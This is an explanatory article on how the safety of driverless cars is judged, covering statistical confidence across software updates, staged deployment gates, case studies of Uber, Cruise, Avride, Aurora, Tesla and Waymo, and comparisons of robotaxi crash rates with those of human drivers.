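Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles needed with a θ of 90%. If φ is 100%, all those miles count for the new version, which needs no more testing to support the same claim. If φ is 99%, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death, and if φ is 80%, about 170 million.

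Surprisingly, an updated car needs more miles than the 69 million required of a car with no history, because the 90% belief applied only to the old version, and the assessor knows only that the new one is probably no worse. In the worst case, the old version was nearly perfect and the update made the car slightly more dangerous than a human driver. No number of miles driven by the old version can rule that out. The developer could instead verify the new version in the same way that justified the original 90%, and then start again, needing 69 million miles.

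Small doubts also accumulate over many updates. If an assessor is 99% sure that each of ten updates did no harm, confidence that the last version is no worse than the first may be only 90%. If the assessor then counts only the first version's miles as earlier evidence, the latest version would need about 117 million clean miles by the same formula. At Waymo's pace that would take more than six months, which is too long for a company that updates weekly.

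Miles driven by earlier versions can count in full if the developer shows convincingly that each change maintains or improves safety. Bishop and colleagues note that any error would then be pessimistic, since the newer version would be at least as safe as its record suggests. It is difficult to prove that every update is harmless for learned software, because a repair for one situation can change behaviour in another. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to such software might move the failure rate up and down with no lasting improvement.

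Another possible link is a safety monitor that the updates don't change. If the monitor catches most dangerous errors, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the driving software changes. Zhao and colleagues treat this only as a first approximation, because an update also changes which errors the monitor has to catch.

The same formula applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city. Here φ is the confidence that the roads there are no more dangerous for the car, and a company moving from Phoenix to San Francisco would struggle to defend a high value.

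### Failures recorded without their type

Even if the software never changes, the way a company records failures can affect what an assessor can conclude from the miles driven. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to let the driving software continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They compared an assessor who knows which type of failure occurred with one who knows only the total number of failures.

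As long as there are no failures, the two assessors reach the same conclusion. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the assessor knows only the total, the cautious calculation requires roughly another 10 billion correct decisions to restore 95% confidence in the earlier claim. If the assessor also knows the type, the calculation can require about 10 trillion.

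The difference arises because a good monitor might be much less likely to make one type of mistake than the other. Suppose good monitors sometimes raise false alarms but almost never miss a danger. A missed danger is then strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. If the event is logged only as a "failure", it could have been a false alarm, so it looks less serious. If an assessor cannot rule out that good monitors never make one type of mistake, then after seeing that mistake the assessor can never regain confidence, however long the monitor runs without failing again.

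For logs that don't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad suggest that the assessor work out the lowest justifiable confidence for every combination of failure types that fits the total, and use the smallest result. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. Their numbers are illustrative and concern single decisions by one component, so they do not translate into miles driven by a robotaxi. But the same problem could arise wherever a company reports only a total of crashes or interventions. Recording the type of each failure from the start takes much less effort than running trillions of extra tests.

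### Whether the starting confidence can be trusted

All these calculations depend on someone's judgement of θ. Raising it from 90% to 95% removes the need for the last 69 million miles of testing, and no one can tell from road data in advance which value is right. A company that wants to launch has a reason to prefer the higher value.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the share of similar systems, with similar verification, that turned out to meet their targets. By the rule of Littlewood and Strigini described earlier, an assessor who starts from ignorance would need eight comparable systems, all of them successful, to reach 90%. Driverless cars have no such history. Koopman wrote in 2026 that no company had enough data for a credible fatality rate. For now, θ must rest on arguments about design, simulation and the verification of safety monitors. Such arguments have failed badly before.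 Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Structured interviews can make the judgement less arbitrary. Experts look at the evidence and rate how surprised they would be by different failures, and an analyst converts their answers into probabilities. Salako and Muhammad cite US nuclear risk assessments that used such formal methods. These methods are meant to make the reasoning easier to inspect and less prone to bias, not to find a single correct number. If several values of θ remain defensible, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each.

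Even without θ in the calculation, whoever allows the first car onto a public road must already believe that it is reasonably safe, and the RAND calculation does not show where that belief comes from. Strigini similarly wrote in the 2025 mailing-list discussion that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions to support confidence before operation. He also conceded that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand.

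Stating θ at least gives a regulator something specific to dispute. If a company claims that θ is 90% and the regulator accepts only 50%, the distance needed to support the claim about deaths rises from 69 million to 273 million miles, nearly the same as the RAND figure.

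## How staged operation has worked in practice

Developers raise their confidence in a car by moving it through stages, each with more exposure or less human supervision. At a gate between stages, the company or a regulator decides whether the evidence so far justifies the next one. Uber and Cruise had each passed several gates before crashes halted their programmes, in 2018 and 2023 respectively.

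### The stages and their gates

The order below is typical for a robotaxi, although companies sometimes run two stages at once or skip one.

| Stage | Evidence | What it cannot reveal | Typical gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and closed course | Behaviour in staged situations, repeated many times | Situations that nobody staged, and errors in the simulator | The car passes a required set of scenarios |
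| Silent running beside a human driver | What the software perceives and plans in real traffic | How traffic would respond to the software's own driving | Engineers can explain where the software's plans differ from the human's driving |
| Safety driver | Real driving, with takeovers marking possible errors | What would have happened without the takeovers | The company accepts a safety case for removing the driver |
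| Driverless with employees | Whether the car and its remote assistants cope alone | How ordinary passengers behave, and rare severe failures | No serious incident over a set period |
| Limited public service | Crash and injury rates in daily use | Death rates, and conditions outside the service area | Crash rates below the human benchmark |
| New cities | Whether the software copes with unfamiliar streets and habits | Local events that have not happened since the launch | A shorter repeat of the earlier stages |
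| Freeways and bad weather | Performance at high speed, or with poor grip and visibility | Conditions worse than any so far | Separate approval for each condition |

In silent running, the software receives the sensor data and plans each manoeuvre while a human drives. If the software planned to pull out in front of a van but the human waited, the recording cannot show whether the van would have braked.

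Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and tested with safety drivers for years. In November 2017 it announced that some of its cars were running in the Phoenix suburbs with nobody in the driver's seat, at first with employees as passengers. It started a paid service there in December 2018, but most of those cars still had safety drivers. Driverless rides opened to the general public only in October 2020. Waymo later offered driverless rides in San Francisco and on freeways to employees first, then to the public.

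| Setting | Driverless with employees | Open to the general public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | November 2017 | October 2020 | 35 months |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 months |
| Freeways | January 2024 | November 2025 | 22 months |

Autonomous cars were introduced to freeways late, even though freeways have few pedestrians and no junctions with traffic lights. A car that can't determine what to do can usually stop on a city street, but stopping in a lane at 65 mph is dangerous, so the car's fallback has to work much better on a freeway.

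Public service also brings crashes that rarely happen in earlier stages. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,437 crashes of cars with automated driving systems that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. In about a quarter of the crashes where another vehicle sideswiped a driverless car, the car was picking up a passenger. In some of these, the passenger had opened a door into traffic. None of the roughly 30 sideswipes of cars with a safety driver aboard happened during a pick-up.

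Waymo now needs months instead of years to launch in a new city, but a short launch period may miss local weather. It opened in Dallas in February 2026, and experience from that dry month could not have shown how its cars would handle spring storms. *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (Dallas Observer, 2026) reports that by late May the company had suspended service there and in five other cities because its cars might drive into floodwater.

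### Aurora's truck route in Texas

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, started on freeways. Its trucks could follow one fixed route between depots, so the company needed a safety case only for the road between Dallas and Houston. However, a loaded truck has a much longer stopping distance than a car and fewer safe places to stop.

For several years Aurora hauled customers' freight with safety drivers aboard. It also published an "Autonomy Readiness Measure", the share of claims it had completed in its safety case for the route. In October 2024 the safety case was unfinished, and Aurora postponed the driverless launch from the end of that year to April 2025.

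Aurora ran its first driverless loads around 1 May 2025, by day and in good weather. Within weeks Paccar, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but maintained that the trucks could operate safely without the observer. The company added night driving that summer and a route to El Paso in the autumn.

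By October 2025, Aurora's software had driven about 100,000 miles without a human in control. Drivers with the average US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles would have had less than a one in ten chance of injuring anyone over that distance. Even a perfect record would therefore have been weak evidence of safety, so Aurora had to base its decision to expand mainly on the safety case.

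### Why disengagement counts do not measure safety

A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during a test. The software may hand over after detecting a fault, or the safety driver may take over. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) calls the distance between disengagements a crude metric because some have nothing to do with safety. Disengagements still seem a convenient measure of progress because they are far more common than crashes and California has published companies' counts.

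A driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable or an unusual junction makes them nervous. The log can also omit real danger. Zhao and colleagues point out that a car may do something hazardous that neither the software nor the driver notices, and avoid a crash by luck. They add that judging companies by their number of takeovers encourages them to reduce that number instead of improving safety. For example, a company could tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

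The number of disengagements also depends on the driver, whose attention may slip as the car improves. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99.9% of these errors. After a year of updates it makes one every 100,000 miles, but the driver has grown to trust it and catches only 99%. Disengagements have fallen by about 90%, but there is still one uncaught error per 10 million miles. If the company removes the driver, there will be one every 100,000 miles. If each of these ends in a crash, the crash rate will be about five times the human rate in the RAND report.

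A falling trend in disengagements is no safer a guide to removing the driver than a low count. Zhao and colleagues report that statistical models fitted to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements could forecast later ones, which helps in planning tests. But the decision to remove the driver concerns the latest version of the software. If the last update made the car worse, a model fitted to earlier versions will keep predicting improvement until failures start to appear.

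Takeovers do not always prevent the crash. In 28% of the 65 crashes from 2021 that Espeland analysed, a safety driver had deliberately switched off the automation before the impact. Espeland's figures for sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction suggest that some takeovers may cause collisions. The test car struck the other vehicle in 8 of 24 cases after a deliberate takeover, compared with 8 of 242 cases for driverless cars. These figures do not prove that the takeovers were to blame, because drivers mostly take over when something is already going wrong. Espeland makes no safety claims from the data.

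Studying individual disengagements is more useful than counting them. Engineers can replay each one in a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not acted. In 2020 Waymo published results of this kind for about 6 million miles of driving around Phoenix. Of the 47 collisions or minor contacts it reported, 29 happened only in simulation. The simulated results depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

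### Uber's crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit was at the safety-driver stage on 18 March 2018, when one of its cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, hit her at 39 mph. The table follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s reconstruction of what the software did, published in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

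| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around |
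| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds a warning and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving sideways into the car's lane. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for people doing so.

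Uber's engineers added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms. In an emergency, the software waited for the hazard to disappear or for the driver to act, but it didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact.

Uber was relying on the driver to handle the situation that its software could not. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

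The NTSB described the safety driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. Research in aviation and other fields has found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail less often. The safety-driver stage therefore becomes less safe in one respect as the software improves and begins to look ready for the next stage.

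Uber had passed a gate a few months earlier without testing for this problem. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single driver, which let it run more cars. It justified the change by citing the simpler tablet it had installed for recording events rather than evidence that one person could stay attentive. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy.

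Uber's driving record did not look alarming, but it measured the car and its drivers together rather than the car alone. The fleet had completed the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that the Volvo's braking could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the impact speed.

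### Avride's crashes with an operator aboard

An attentive safety driver may still have too little time to act. Avride has offered public rides through Uber in Dallas since December 2025, with an operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 16 Avride crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with the software driving and an operator aboard. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

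In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles. The company explained in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), that the software could make a vehicle swerve or change lanes with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. Avride counted 21 incidents in the inquiry, while NHTSA counted 16, and the company did not explain the difference.

Uber's driver had time to intervene but was not watching. Avride's operators had too little time to intervene, even if they were watching. A safety driver protects well against errors that develop slowly, such as drifting towards a parked car, but much less against a sudden swerve. A company therefore needs some evidence about sudden errors even before it tests with a safety driver aboard.

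The recall covers only sideways movements, not the cars' failure to slow for vehicles ahead or to avoid stationary objects. Avride released updates for the lane-change fault between January and March, before NHTSA opened its inquiry, but its safety board did not decide until August that the fault had to be reported as a defect. Another update warns operators of an imminent collision, so Avride still expects them to catch some errors.

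### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was further along than Uber had been. In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had Cruise halve its active fleet.

On 2 October another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. The robotaxi stopped but misclassified the crash as a side impact (Fortune, 2024). It then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her 20 feet. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had failed to locate her, misjudged which part of the car had hit her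 and was mistaken about the car's position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and remained stopped.

Pulling over normally makes a car safer after a fault or a minor collision, but in this case it caused further injury. Testing with a safety driver would probably not reveal the danger, because the driver would take control and keep the car still after running someone over. Developers therefore have to use simulation or track tests to check what the software does after a crash, before they remove the driver.

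Cruise then failed to tell some regulators about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had planned to show officials a video without explaining it, but that poor internet connections had interfered with the playback. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds. The suspension covered public service and driverless testing but left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in force, so legally the company had gone back two stages.

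Cruise never recovered. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise later admitted to giving NHTSA a false report to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

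### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

Aviation offers an example of gates based on a measured failure rate. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners close enough to an airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to approve routes up to 120 minutes away in 1985, and up to 180 minutes in 1988. Approval for these extended operations, known as ETOPS, depends on how often an engine type shuts down in flight across the world's fleet.

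| Permitted flying time from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 |

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a twin-engine aircraft loses an engine about 4 × 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. If the aircraft is then three hours from an airport, the other engine has about a 6 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing before landing. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ double failures per flight hour, close to the aviation target of one catastrophe per billion hours. That rate is too low to measure directly, but single shutdowns are common enough to count. The FAA originally looked for about 250,000 engine-hours of experience. An engine type that just met the shutdown limit for flying up to 180 minutes from an airport would have about five shutdowns in that time.

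Multiplying the rates is valid only if the engines fail independently. The same maintenance mistake could disable both, so the rules restrict one mechanic from doing the same work on both engines during a single visit. Airlines must also keep measuring the shutdown rate, and if its 12-month average rises above a set limit, they must investigate and report to the FAA.

Driverless cars have no measure that works as well as engine shutdowns do for aircraft. An engine shutdown is easy to define, and engineers understand how two of them lead to a crash. A disengagement depends on a person's judgement, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate deaths from the number of disengagements. Car companies also change their software much more often than airlines change engines.

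Even in aviation, regulators have not always required a service record. In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 for routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before the aircraft entered service, after extensive design work and testing that included about 1,000 flights by one aircraft. The FAA could rely on long experience with similar engines, but developers of driverless cars do not yet have such experience with similar software.

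### What makes a gate effective

A gate is useful only if the car can fail it, and a company that sets its criteria after seeing the results can choose ones its car already meets. The ETOPS limits were public before an airline applied. Aurora's published measure made it harder to launch on the original date with the safety case unfinished, but Aurora still wrote its own claims and judged when they were complete. Uber had no comparable test for moving to a single driver.

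The company also needs to be able to return to an earlier stage. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restricted its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, put two people in each car and monitored their attention in real time. Waymo was slower to pull back in 2026. After an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April, Waymo thought it could fix the software without interrupting service, the Dallas Observer reported. It suspended service in the six cities only after videos from Atlanta showed two more cars stopped in floodwater. Pulling back becomes more expensive as a fleet grows and more customers depend on it, so the decision is more credible if the company has stated in advance what would trigger it.

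Outsiders need data to check either kind of decision. Arizona had no process for reviewing applications to test automated cars when Uber's car killed the woman in Tempe. The NTSB recommended that the state create one and that NHTSA require and evaluate safety reports from every company testing on public roads. Since 2021 NHTSA has required crash reports, and these prompted the Avride inquiry. But companies file these reports only after the gate has failed, and they can leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did. Koopman (2024) notes that the technical analysis in the published investigation into Cruise was redacted.

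### Tesla's path to driverless service

Tesla reached driverless service by a different route. Its customers had driven billions of miles with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that they must supervise. Tesla could collect recordings from far more places than any test fleet could visit. But customers are not trained safety drivers, and they choose when to use the system and when to take over, so a low crash rate in their cars is weak evidence that the software would perform well alone.

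In June 2025 Tesla began offering robotaxi rides to invited passengers in Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car and stop it if necessary. Seven months later, on 22 January 2026, it started carrying passengers without a monitor. Waymo had taken almost three years to go from its first driverless cars to a service open to the public, although Tesla's first driverless rides used only a few cars and others in Austin still had monitors. Tesla could also benefit from a decade of progress in machine learning.

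Tesla did not publish a failure rate that its cars had to meet before it removed the monitors. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had instead given a date, telling investors in October 2025 that he expected the cars to run without safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year. During 2025 Tesla also had NHTSA keep the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes confidential, so outsiders could count the crashes but could not tell what the software had done.

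Between July and October 2026, Tesla's total driverless mileage grew from about 380,000 to 3.1 million. Under the simplest version of confidence bootstrapping, to be 90% confident of completing the added miles without a mishap, Tesla would have needed to be about 85% confident beforehand that the cars had no dangerous fault. Tesla has reported no injuries over the whole distance, but it has not published evidence that would have let an outsider derive the 85% figure.

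## What the crash record shows against human drivers

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough driverless mileage for outsiders to compare its crash rate with human drivers' across several cities. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do in the same places. The size of the gap depends a good deal on how researchers calculate the human rate.

### How to build a fair comparison

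Comparing the crash rates of driverless fleets and human drivers requires the crashes and miles of each, but these figures are hard to make comparable. Until June 2025, US companies running driverless fleets had to report almost any contact to NHTSA. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human crash data come from police reports, and NHTSA estimates that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

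Waymo therefore compares only crashes that are serious enough to appear in both sets of records: those with any reported injury, those in which an airbag deploys, and those with a serious or fatal injury. For crashes with any reported injury, it divides the human rate from police records by 0.68 to account for the missing 32%. It does not correct the other two human rates. Without the correction, Waymo's current 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The correction is a national estimate and may not fit each city.

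Crash rates also depend on where cars drive. Waymo takes its human crash rates from the counties where it operates, counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and two in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of five.

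Another mistake is to compare a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes. When two cars collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's rate counts its own vehicles over its own miles, so it should be compared with 3.3. Compared with 1.9, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look over 70% worse.

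The crash rates for autonomous vehicles and human drivers both include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Police databases don't record fault consistently, and a rate limited to at-fault crashes would miss harm that a car helps to cause by behaving oddly, for example by stopping in an unexpected place.

### Waymo's own results

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers. According to eWeek's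 *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study also found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

The newest release, which Waymo announced on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
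| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies little from city to city, while the human benchmark more than triples between Phoenix and San Francisco, so most of the variation in the last column comes from the benchmark. An error in the benchmark would therefore change the result more than an unusually good or bad year for Waymo's cars.

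Waymo had 95% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark for human drivers predicts. It states that the difference was 55 crashes, which implies that it had about three and the benchmark predicts 58. The rates for each city suggest that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. With only three crashes, chance could have shifted the result, but an exact Poisson interval puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%. The count could rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

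The next table shows the number of injury crashes by type over the same miles.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
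| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Usually another driver hits the Waymo from behind, and the Waymo can do little to prevent it.

### The insurance institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the minor crashes from the robotaxi data instead of correcting the human data for unreported crashes. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

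The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and merging these left 977 incidents. After reading the written description of each, the researchers dropped incidents that were not on a public road, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

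Waymo accounted for 89 of these, 64 of them in driverless operation over about 50 million miles. The driverless rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
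| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and, by its own method, has had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

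The study also found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference.

### Why the two estimates differ

The 68% figure covers police-reportable crashes, which may involve only a dented door, while Waymo's 82% figure covers crashes that hurt someone. When Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

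Some of the remaining gap comes from cautious counting, which included 39 "maybe" cases among the 64 crashes. Counting only the other 25 would make Waymo's crash rate 88% lower than the human rate.

San Francisco is the hardest city to compare. Its human crash rate in the IIHS study is only about half that of Phoenix, partly because California police data leave out many damage-only crashes. Waymo (2025) gave this omission as one reason for removing police-reported crashes from its main results. In San Francisco, 53% of the human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which fits that explanation. Arizona also requires a report for damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California.

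The injury results match closely, at 81% and 82%, but the match is less reassuring because the two human benchmarks are so different. For human drivers in San Francisco, the IIHS study uses a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo uses 6.71. Correcting the IIHS rate for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location. The IIHS study averages over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive most.

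Waymo's own rate differs between the studies too. Waymo includes any alleged injury, but the IIHS researchers left out cases such as someone who complained of pain and then drove off. Across all the cities, Waymo's figures are about two and a half times as high as theirs for both its cars and human drivers, so the ratio is nearly the same. This agreement supports the conclusion that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile, but it does not establish how often human drivers injure people on those streets.

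### What the mileage can show about deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 2.4 deaths over the 220 million miles Waymo had driven by March 2026, and about three over the 271.3 million it had driven by June.

This rate is a poor match for Waymo's data. It covers all US roads, including freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. It also counts people killed, while Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes, and a single death may involve two or more vehicles. The IIHS study offers a closer benchmark. Over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in the four urban areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be involved in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

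Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, killing a man. One of the vehicles was an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. The Waymo was not at fault, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include this one, just as the figure for human drivers includes cars hit in the same way.

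Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It has had three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, though outstanding police reports could add to that total, so the number of fatal crashes is probably between one and three. The table shows how often a fleet no safer than human drivers would have so few by chance.

| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Chance if three were expected | Chance if six were expected |
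|---|---|---|
| One | 21% | 2% |
| Two or fewer | 43% | 6% |
| Three or fewer | 66% | 15% |

Only one fatal crash against six expected would be statistically significant, and a second fatal crash would make the result non-significant. The figure of six is also uncertain. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, and slower streets see fewer deaths. But Waymo also drives mostly in dense areas, where there are more people to hit. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths.

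A firmer answer may come soon. The RAND formula requires about 580 million miles to confirm an 80% reduction from the national death rate, but about 290 million if the human rate is 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles. At the end of June, Waymo was about a month of driving short of the lower figure.

Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the drivers who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other drivers. But human mistakes caused all of these crashes, so the simulations cannot include deaths from mistakes that only software would make.

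### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employees co-wrote most of the studies. The studies use crash reports that companies must file by law, and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat its calculations. The IIHS researchers reached a similar result with their own reading of the reports, but they are not fully independent of Waymo, since Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. They also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. Those figures are the weakest part of the evidence, but 64 crashes would match the human rate only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

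Waymo's cars may also have easier conditions. Quartz (2026) reported the objection that they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Comparing them with people on the same kinds of road answers part of this objection. The results do not cover freeways, where Waymo has too few miles for a separate comparison, or snow, which is rare in all five areas. Weather can also skew the comparison within those areas, because the human figures include any storms during which Waymo suspends service. Time of day may make Waymo's conditions harder, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Nobody has the hourly mileage data needed to correct for this.

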